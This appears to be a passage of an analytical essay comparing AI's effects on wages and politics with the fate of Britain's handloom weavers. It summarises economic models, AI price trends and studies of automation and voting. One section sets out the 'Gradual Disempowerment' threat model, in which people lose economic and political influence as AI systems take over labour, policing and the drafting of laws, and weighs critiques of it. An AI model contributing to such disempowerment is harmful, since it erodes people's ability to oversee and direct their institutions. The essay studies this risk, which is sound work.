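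Cotton weaving fits one extension of the model quite well. In it, some capital can do only one kind of work, and machines that can do a newly automated task are scarce at first. As firms install more of them, pay for that task falls until workers have left it, and wages start to rise only after that. Power looms could only weave, and investment in them lowered what hand weavers could earn, while investment in buildings, mines and railways created work for others. But the model's workers change tasks immediately, and the weavers took decades. The collapse that follows full automation in the model has no counterpart in the weavers' record, because the mills and railways still needed a great many people.

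### Paying people for the computing power they save

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where wages would settle if AGI existed and computing power kept growing. The answer depends on whether work is bottleneck or supplementary. To keep growing, the economy needs more bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy. It can grow without more supplementary work, which might include hospitality, crafts and live performance. Restrepo finds that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to people alone would hold back the rest of the economy.

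In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck and all workers have the same skills, total output becomes

output = A × (Q + c × H)

where Q is the amount of computing power, H the number of workers, c the computing power a machine needs to replace one worker, and A the output that each unit of computing power adds. A worker adds as much as c units of computing power, so the wage is A × c. This is the wage ceiling again, with the cost of the machine set by what else the computing power could produce.

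The wage in this formula does not depend on Q. If there is just enough computing power to replace the whole workforce, workers receive half of all income. If computing power then grows a hundredfold, their share drops to about 1 per cent, but each worker earns the same as before. People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them with machines, because otherwise it would be worth replacing them.

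Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot lower total wages below their pre-AGI level. A representative group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce exactly what they did before AGI. In a competitive economy, moving them there cannot raise total output, so they must already earn at least that much outside the zone. The argument assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the workers in the zone also needed land or energy, they would have to outbid the AI economy for it.

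Restrepo's result differs from Korinek and Suh's because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no computing power or other capital, whereas in Korinek and Suh's, machines already do 61 per cent of tasks and make labour scarce. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy without any machines. Total wages could therefore stay above what unaided people could produce and still be far below what people earn today.

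The weavers show why such a guarantee would not protect a single trade. They still made cloth as they had in the golden age, but they had to trade it for food, and their customers could buy cloth for less elsewhere. A self-sufficient zone would have needed its own farmers, land and buyers. Ulster's weavers came closer because many grew part of their food, but their pay per yard still fell by about two-fifths.

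In Restrepo's account, how suddenly wages fall depends on what is holding automation back. If machines can already do the work but computing power is scarce, automation spreads slowly and workers have time to move to other jobs. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for an invention, pay can drop overnight when machines become able to do the last task a group of workers can do. Power looms spread slowly, but the automation of telephone exchanges was closer to the sudden case for operators in any one city.

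### Comparative advantage

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people could keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything. Smith bases this on comparative advantage, the principle that people should do what they are best at compared with the other things they could do. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from deals.

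Smith gives an example from medicine. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can provide either a doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while an appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so it makes more sense to have the AI do the engineering and the human see the patient.

The doctor keeps the job in this example because computing power is scarce. Suppose it becomes so plentiful that the amount needed for one appointment is worth only $100 in its best other use. An AI appointment then costs $100. If five human appointments do as much good as one with the AI, the human doctor can charge at most $20 for each. Medicine may still be the doctor's comparative advantage, but the pay has fallen by 90 per cent. *Why I'm worried about job loss* also argues that comparative advantage alone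 does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

Smith argues that cheap AI would make society richer and that people would then find valuable new uses for it, so its price in other uses would keep rising. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* similarly predicts that demand for computing power will grow faster than its cost falls. Restrepo's model supports this only in part. In it, the value of a unit of computing power falls at first and then levels off above zero, so wages do not vanish, but they stop growing. If AI also speeds up science, each unit produces more over time and wages rise with it. The optimistic case therefore depends on continuing discovery as well as comparative advantage.

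The comparative advantage argument also requires that people can afford what they live on. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they lost that work once the land and human effort spent on keeping them had more profitable uses. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* applies this to people: if the resources that keep a person alive could produce more work when used for AI, comparative advantage would protect that person only in theory. Smith acknowledges this danger and, in a later repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, explains that the argument requires limits that apply to AI and not to people. The repost favours some restriction on the land and energy that data centres use. Chip production may also limit AI, since the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years.

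The weavers are good evidence that people can be fully employed and still poor. In the Padiham survey of 1833, nearly everyone able to work was fully employed, yet their families were desperately poor. Mills left some fabrics to the weavers because they worked for so little. Comparative advantage keeps people employed in this way when other work is closed to them. Pay could be poor even when machines were scarce. In 1817, when power looms were still very scarce, an Oldham weaver earned less than half of what he had in 1814.

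### Work that people want a person to do

Customers might pay for human work even when a machine could do it just as well. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Ricardo made a similar point when he wrote that workers gain if the rich spend their income on servants instead of furniture.

The condition for scarce labour shows how much of this work an economy would need. People remain scarce as long as the share of tasks that only they do is larger than

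1 / (1 + K/L)

A rich economy could keep wages high by reserving quite a small part of its work for people. That share must be above 9 per cent when there are ten units of capital per worker, but 1 per cent is enough when there are a hundred.

This result holds only if the economy cannot expand without the reserved tasks. Restrepo doubts that many personal services meet this condition, and treats hospitality and entertainment as possible examples of supplementary work, where the cost of a machine still limits pay. Restrepo also questions how long a preference for people would last. Parents who insist on a human doctor might reconsider if an AI with far greater resources could diagnose their sick child better. Korinek and Suh similarly suggest that human judges would be hard to defend if machines proved much fairer. The preference seems most likely to last where customers are paying for the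 human presence itself, as at a live concert, but such work seems unlikely to employ most of the population.

A government could also keep labor scarce by slowing automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, this keeps wages growing, but the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it could have.

Cloth buyers cared so little for handwork that some dealers passed it off as machine-made. But calico buyers never met the weaver, so this is weak evidence about whether people would prefer human nurses or teachers. Domestic service is a closer comparison. Servants fared better than weavers, but no machine could replace them.

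### How quickly is AI getting cheaper?

The price of AI has fallen much faster than the 20 per cent a year in the translator's example, though estimates vary with what they measure. Companies usually charge for AI by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds that token prices have halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Prices for the most advanced models show no clear trend, because models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

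The price of a given result has fallen faster, because newer, smaller models can do what only large ones once could. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates the fall at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, scoring about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Each token cost more in December, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of threefold to nearly 25-fold a year for two other mathematics tests.

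| Measure | Fall in a year |
|---|---|
| Token price, cheapest models (Du) | 47% |
| Token price, mid-range models (Du) | 36% |
| Cost of a correct answer, AIME 2024 (cited in *The Price of Progress*) | 69% |
| Cost of a correct answer, MATH 500 (cited in *The Price of Progress*) | 96% |
| Cost of a given level of ability (Epoch AI) | 80–90% |

For comparison, the effective speed of the power loom rose by about 3 per cent a year between 1803 and 1860. If the cost of the translator's machine fell by four-fifths each year, the ceiling would fall from £2,000 to £400 in the first year.

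Benchmarks probably overstate how quickly ordinary work is getting cheaper. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and can be less reliable elsewhere. It also considers its own earlier analysis, which found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, less than ideal as evidence. Long tasks also need more tokens. Gartner (2026) estimates that AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. If prices fell at Du's rate for the cheapest models, offsetting that increase would take between 2.5 and 5.5 years. Gartner also expects AI providers to keep some of the savings.

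New AI abilities tend to start out expensive and become cheap quickly. Epoch AI imagines a software job that AI can first do for $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $500 two years later. A worker whose pay looked safe because AI was too expensive might have only a year or two to prepare.

### From the price of a task to a person's pay

A very low price for one task need not determine the pay of a whole occupation. Suppose AI can do a theoretical physics calculation for $3 that takes an expert a day. A physicist who did only such calculations could earn at most $15 for a five-day week.

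This would not cut physicists' salaries to $15 a week, because calculation is only part of their job. They also decide what is worth calculating, design experiments, teach and judge whether a result matters. If calculations take up one day in five, cheap AI frees that day for other work. It could even make physicists more valuable, as cheap yarn made weavers more valuable in the 1790s, if there are many questions worth asking and the work of calculation had limited how many they could pursue.

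The $3 also doesn't include the cost of checking the answer. If one answer in fifty is wrong, a careful user has to check the important ones, and an hour of an expert's time costs far more than the calculation.

These protections last only while AI cannot do the rest of the job as cheaply. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano 2025) describes a model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb in which abundant AI displaces routine workers and people move to tasks at the frontier of knowledge. But AI may become able to do those tasks cheaply too. Even before it does, pay for the remaining work could fall if people whose jobs consisted mainly of calculation compete for it.

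A plain cotton weaver had less protection because the power loom did nearly all of his job and the manufacturer bought nothing else from him. The closest modern equivalent is a freelancer who sells one kind of finished work, such as translations priced by the word. The client can compare that price with the cost of a machine translation and offer less for the next document. Salaried employees are less exposed to this kind of cut.

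However, a lower rate per piece does not always mean lower earnings. Suppose the translator in the earlier example stops translating from scratch at £50 a document and corrects machine drafts at £20 each. The rate has fallen by 60 per cent, but a translator who can correct 50 drafts a week still earns £1,000. All translators can earn this much only if clients want two and a half times as many translations. If clients want the same number as before, 40 translators can do the work of 100, and the other 60 will offer to do it for less than £20.

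## Will workers displaced by AI be able to win protection through politics?

Workers displaced by AI have a better chance of winning protection than the handloom weavers had, mainly because nearly all adults in democracies can vote. But votes help a displaced minority only if many other people share their fears or sympathise with them. Workers may lose other kinds of influence as employers and governments come to need them less. So far, members of parliament have talked much more about speeding up the adoption of AI than about compensating the people it displaces.

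Some researchers expect hardship to cause a backlash that slows the technology or redistributes its gains. Others expect people to lose political influence along with their economic value, which would leave them least able to demand help when they most need it.

### Concessions to prevent a revolt

In the nineteenth century, European elites gave the vote to people likely to use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they did so because they feared revolution and had no other believable way to promise to share their wealth.

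In their model, the poor are a majority but cannot vote. A revolt would be hopeless in most years, but in some years, which come with probability q, it would succeed. The elite can prevent it by offering either money or the vote. Money costs the elite less, but the payments stop once the danger has passed, and the poor know this. If each poor person receives a transfer T only in dangerous years, a promise made in such a year is worth

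T × [1 + βq / (1 − β)]

where β is the weight people give to next year's income compared with this year's. With the vote, the poor can collect T every year, which is worth T / (1 − β).

Suppose that T is £10, β is 0.9, and a revolt would leave each poor person £50 better off. The vote is worth £100, so granting it always prevents a revolt. If dangerous years come once in ten years, the promise of money is worth £19, so the elite has to concede the vote. If they come every other year, the promise is worth £55, so the elite can keep power by paying. A frequent threat can therefore make democracy less likely, because it makes the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, created a welfare state while its old elite kept control of the government.

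Their strongest British evidence is the timing of reforms, which followed unrest. Earl Grey, who introduced the reform bill of 1831 after years of riots, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The Reform Act of 1867 followed a sharp downturn and riots in Hyde Park, and increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes then rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. Unrest abroad may have had a similar effect. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands adopted democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

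But unrest often failed. Parliament restricted public meetings after Peterloo and rejected the Chartists' petitions. The reform of 1832 also fits the model poorly, since it left Britain with only 813,000 voters in a population of about 24 million. In the basic model, giving the vote to a few people does nothing to reassure the poor majority. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest adding a middle class to account for gradual reform. They also accept that changing values and competition between parties probably helped extend the vote.

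### Losing influence as labour loses its value

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary people have had influence largely because economies and governments could not function without them. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and governments broadly provide what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human labour and thought.
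3. As AI takes over this labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Economies and governments already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Losses in one area lead to losses in others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers, for example, can lobby against laws to protect them.
6. If this goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect decisions, and may even struggle to obtain basic necessities.

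For displaced workers, the most important part of the argument is that the state may come to need its citizens less. Governments raise much of their revenue from people's work, and they rely on soldiers and police who can refuse orders. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live off oil revenue and depend little on taxpayers. Paying citizens an income from AI profits would leave part of the problem unsolved, because they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

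In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a government that could suppress any revolt would have no reason to offer money or the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that an elite cannot take the vote back. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that keeping the vote would protect people, since elections could continue while AI systems drafted the laws and advised the politicians who passed them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners, and if they did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. The critique argues that, if AI does what its developers intend, a few owners and officials are more likely to gain extreme power than everyone is to lose power. A commenter on the online post of *Gradual Disempowerment*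 similarly expects AI-run companies to return most of their surplus to shareholders.

This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it does little to reassure a displaced worker who owns no shares. The critic also suggests that societies could deal with these problems as they appear. Waiting is risky for workers, though, because they have the most influence while employers still need them.

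Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. New technologies have often provoked strikes, riots and political movements, and similar resistance could change how AI spreads. Jedlička is probably right that people will resist, but resistance can fail.

### What the weavers' defeats say about both predictions

The weavers' record only weakly supports the prediction that a backlash will succeed. Their petitions, strikes and loom-breaking won them mostly charity and official inquiries. These protests may have added to the fear that led to later reforms, but the reforms came too late for most weavers. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 81 when Parliament passed the Reform Act of 1867. Acemoglu and Robinson's model also assumes that the poor act together because anyone who stays out of a revolt can be denied a share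 of the gains, but weavers had no such way to hold a strike together.

The disempowerment argument explains the weavers' defeats better, but it needs correcting. Britain in the 1820s depended on human labour for nearly everything, and its soldiers could have refused to fire on crowds, yet the weavers had very little influence. A country can depend on workers in general without depending on any particular group. Workers who are easy to replace may therefore lose their influence long before AI can do most jobs. We can't tell from the weavers' record what would happen if employers needed hardly anyone.

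### Why factory workers won limits on their hours

Some handloom weavers joined artisans and factory workers in a successful campaign for shorter mill hours (Creighton, 2021, *The Ten Hours Movement and the Working-Class Family in Mid-Nineteenth Century Britain*). Many trade unionists believed that shorter hours would spread the available work among more people. Weavers also stood to gain because a power loom running ten hours a day instead of thirteen made 23 per cent less cloth.

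Before 1832, fewer than one man in ten could vote, according to Acemoglu and Johnson. Few mill workers or weavers had the vote, so it does not explain why Parliament limited mill hours but refused to set weavers' rates.

Mill workers had more power to disrupt production than cottage weavers did. When cottage weavers stopped work, they left little of the manufacturer's equipment idle. A strike at a mill with 100 power looms idled £4,500 of buildings and machinery. At a 10 per cent return, that cost the owner nearly £9 a week, not counting lost orders. But this power was limited, since the Stockport mill owner defeated his power-loom weavers in 1818 by bringing in replacements. It is also unlikely to explain laws that first protected children, who had the least bargaining power in the mill.

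Allies made more difference. Creighton notes that the movement for shorter mill hours relied on an alliance of Tories and Radicals. Acemoglu and Johnson observe that factory owners were more directly in conflict with workers than the aristocracy was, so landowners had little to lose by voting for shorter hours. They also had little to lose from a minimum rate for weavers, but the Commons rejected it by three to one.

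The public also sympathized more with mill children, whom nobody could blame for their situation, while members of Parliament could tell a grown weaver to find another trade. Yet the public gave generously to weavers in 1826. Mill workers probably gained more from sympathy and allies because their demands were easier to grant.

### What has changed since the weavers

Displaced workers in democracies can now vote, and rich countries have welfare systems that could pay them. But voting would not give them the power it gives the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, where the poor are a majority and all want the same thing. If AI displaced 5 per cent of voters, the rest might care more about cheaper services than about protecting those workers. If it threatened many occupations at once, far more voters would have reason to support protection, although each group would have less bargaining power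 at work.

Jedlička notes that the workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier victims of automation. Hollywood's writers, for example, were hard to replace, like the shawl weavers of Paisley, and when they went on strike in 2023 they won a contract that limits how studios can use AI.

Other educated workers may find it harder to organise. If AI is behind the recent fall in entry-level hiring, many of the people losing out are graduates who never got a first job. They have no workplace to meet in and no employer to strike against. They also live all over the country, whereas the weavers were so concentrated in parts of Lancashire that they could have decided who represented those places if they had had the vote.

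### Automation and voting

Research on industrial robots shows that automation can affect elections. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared American local labour markets by how much their exposure to robots had increased. Donald Trump's 2016 gains over the previous Republican candidate were larger where exposure had increased most. The result held after they allowed for trade, offshoring and differences in population. They also used robot adoption in other countries to check that local conditions were not driving both the robots and the votes.

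By their estimate, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure had not risen in the years before the election, and she would have won the presidency. Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect could have changed the result. The study compares places, so it does not show that displaced workers themselves changed their votes.

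*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) estimates each voter's exposure to automation from the jobs that similar people held beforehand, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how quickly the country adopted robots. According to Inkstick's *The Italian Job Part II*, the paper's main result is that exposure raised the probability of voting for a radical-right party by 2.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 4.8 per cent, in European elections between 1999 and 2015. This is an increase of more than half, but over 90 per cent of exposed voters would still not have voted for the radical right.

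Neither study shows that these votes won workers any protection. *We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier paper by the same European researchers, finds that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics. According to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suspects that the decline of trade unions helps explain why the reaction benefited the right, but the researchers had not yet tested this. Colantone is more hopeful, pointing out in comments published by Bocconi University that companies adopting robots tend to prosper, so their profits could pay for redistribution.

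The strength of a backlash probably depends on what other work people can find. Frey and colleagues note that in twentieth-century America most workers who lost their jobs to machines could move to better-paid ones, and argue that resistance grows when more people lose out. If AI left fewer good alternatives, the political reaction could be stronger than the one to robots. It might also come from different parties, since AI affects more office workers and graduates than robots do.

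### What politicians propose to do about AI and jobs

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find and classify the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. In a test on 538 speeches, the model and a human coder agreed 98 per cent of the time about which were relevant. The table shows which responses the speakers mentioned.

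| Response to AI's effects on work | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Investment and support for adoption | 55.2% |
| Regulation or restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, including income support, shorter hours and basic income | 2.3% |

Politicians still rarely discuss AI and work, although speeches on the subject rose from about 0.2 per cent of all speeches in 2023 to 0.6 per cent in early 2026. They seldom mention compensation, perhaps because few people have yet lost jobs to AI and many countries already have unemployment benefits. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the people AI has harmed are not yet a large enough group to organise politics around compensation.

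Parties disagree most about whether AI is a threat. In speeches that took a clear view, the radical left described AI as a threat to workers about nine times in ten, while conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity 80 to 86 per cent of the time. The radical right gained votes from people exposed to robots, yet it mostly supports faster adoption of AI, so a protest vote can strengthen a party that has no plan to slow the technology. Governing parties, which are able to grant protection, were also more favourable to AI than opposition parties, which could make protection harder to obtain.

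The public may be more willing than politicians to restrict machines. In a 2017 Pew survey cited by Frey and colleagues, 85 per cent of Americans favoured policies limiting machines to dangerous jobs. But the survey predates ChatGPT by five years, and people may support such a limit in a survey without wanting to give up the cheaper goods and services that machines provide.

The most restrictive ideas are still proposals. In October 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders warned in a report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. A few months later, he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres. Green and left-wing members of European parliaments have called for workers to have a right to an explanation and to human oversight when software makes decisions about them.

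Governments have mainly acted to encourage AI or regulate its use. Singapore has made AI adoption central to its economic and workforce strategy. The European Union's 2024 AI law covers systems used to hire and manage workers, but it does not stop employers from replacing workers with AI. Neither policy provides an income for people whose work AI takes over.

### The weavers' options today

Today's workers already have some of the protections that weavers asked for or needed. The table compares them.

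| Kind of help | What happened to the weavers | Today's equivalent | Main weakness if AI can do most work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage floor | Parliament refused it | Minimum wage | Employers can use AI instead |
| Relief | Parish payments and charity | Unemployment benefits, basic income | Depends on continued political support |
| Help to move | A few assisted emigrants | Retraining, relocation grants | Few jobs to move to |
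| Share of capital | Not among their main demands | Public investment funds, individual shareholdings | Depends on the state to protect ownership |

A minimum wage has the same weakness as the weavers' bill of 1835. In the earlier translator example, the most an employer would pay fell to £524 a week by the sixth year. With a legal minimum of £600, the employer would use the machine instead. Freelancers paid by the piece usually have no minimum wage. A minimum wage would still help people whose work AI could not do cheaply, especially if displaced workers were competing for their jobs.

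Relief is much easier to finance now than when each township paid for its own poor, because a national government can tax prosperous regions and companies to support people elsewhere. But unemployment insurance usually depends on previous work, so it may exclude young people who have never had a job. A basic income would include them, but its total cost would be much higher.

Governments can also afford to help far more people change jobs than they could in the 1820s. Retraining usually costs much less relative to pay than the emigration schemes of that time did, and Chueri and Törnberg find that parties of all kinds mention it at similar rates. It suits politicians who want faster AI adoption as well as those who want to protect workers. But retraining will help little if AI can also do the jobs people retrain for.

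Owning a share of capital would give people an income even if their labour earned little. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. Suppose AI doubled national income but reduced labour's share to 20 per cent. For every 100 pounds of income before the change, wages would fall from 60 pounds to 40, while profits would rise from 40 pounds to 160. One-eighth of that 160 pounds would replace the lost wages.

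Owners might try to avoid paying. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, taxation is limited because the rich can move their capital to less productive uses that the government cannot tax. If capital earned 80 per cent as much in those uses, owners would move it once the tax rose above 20 per cent. A tax of one-eighth is below that limit, but the limit would be lower if companies could move their computing abroad at little cost.

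Shares that people already own would be somewhat safer than an annual payment, because a legislature can reduce a payment whenever it sets a budget but would have to confiscate shares from their legal owners. Legal ownership would offer little protection if the government no longer needed its citizens' support. Workers would therefore have a better chance of getting and keeping shares if they demanded them while a strike could still stop production.
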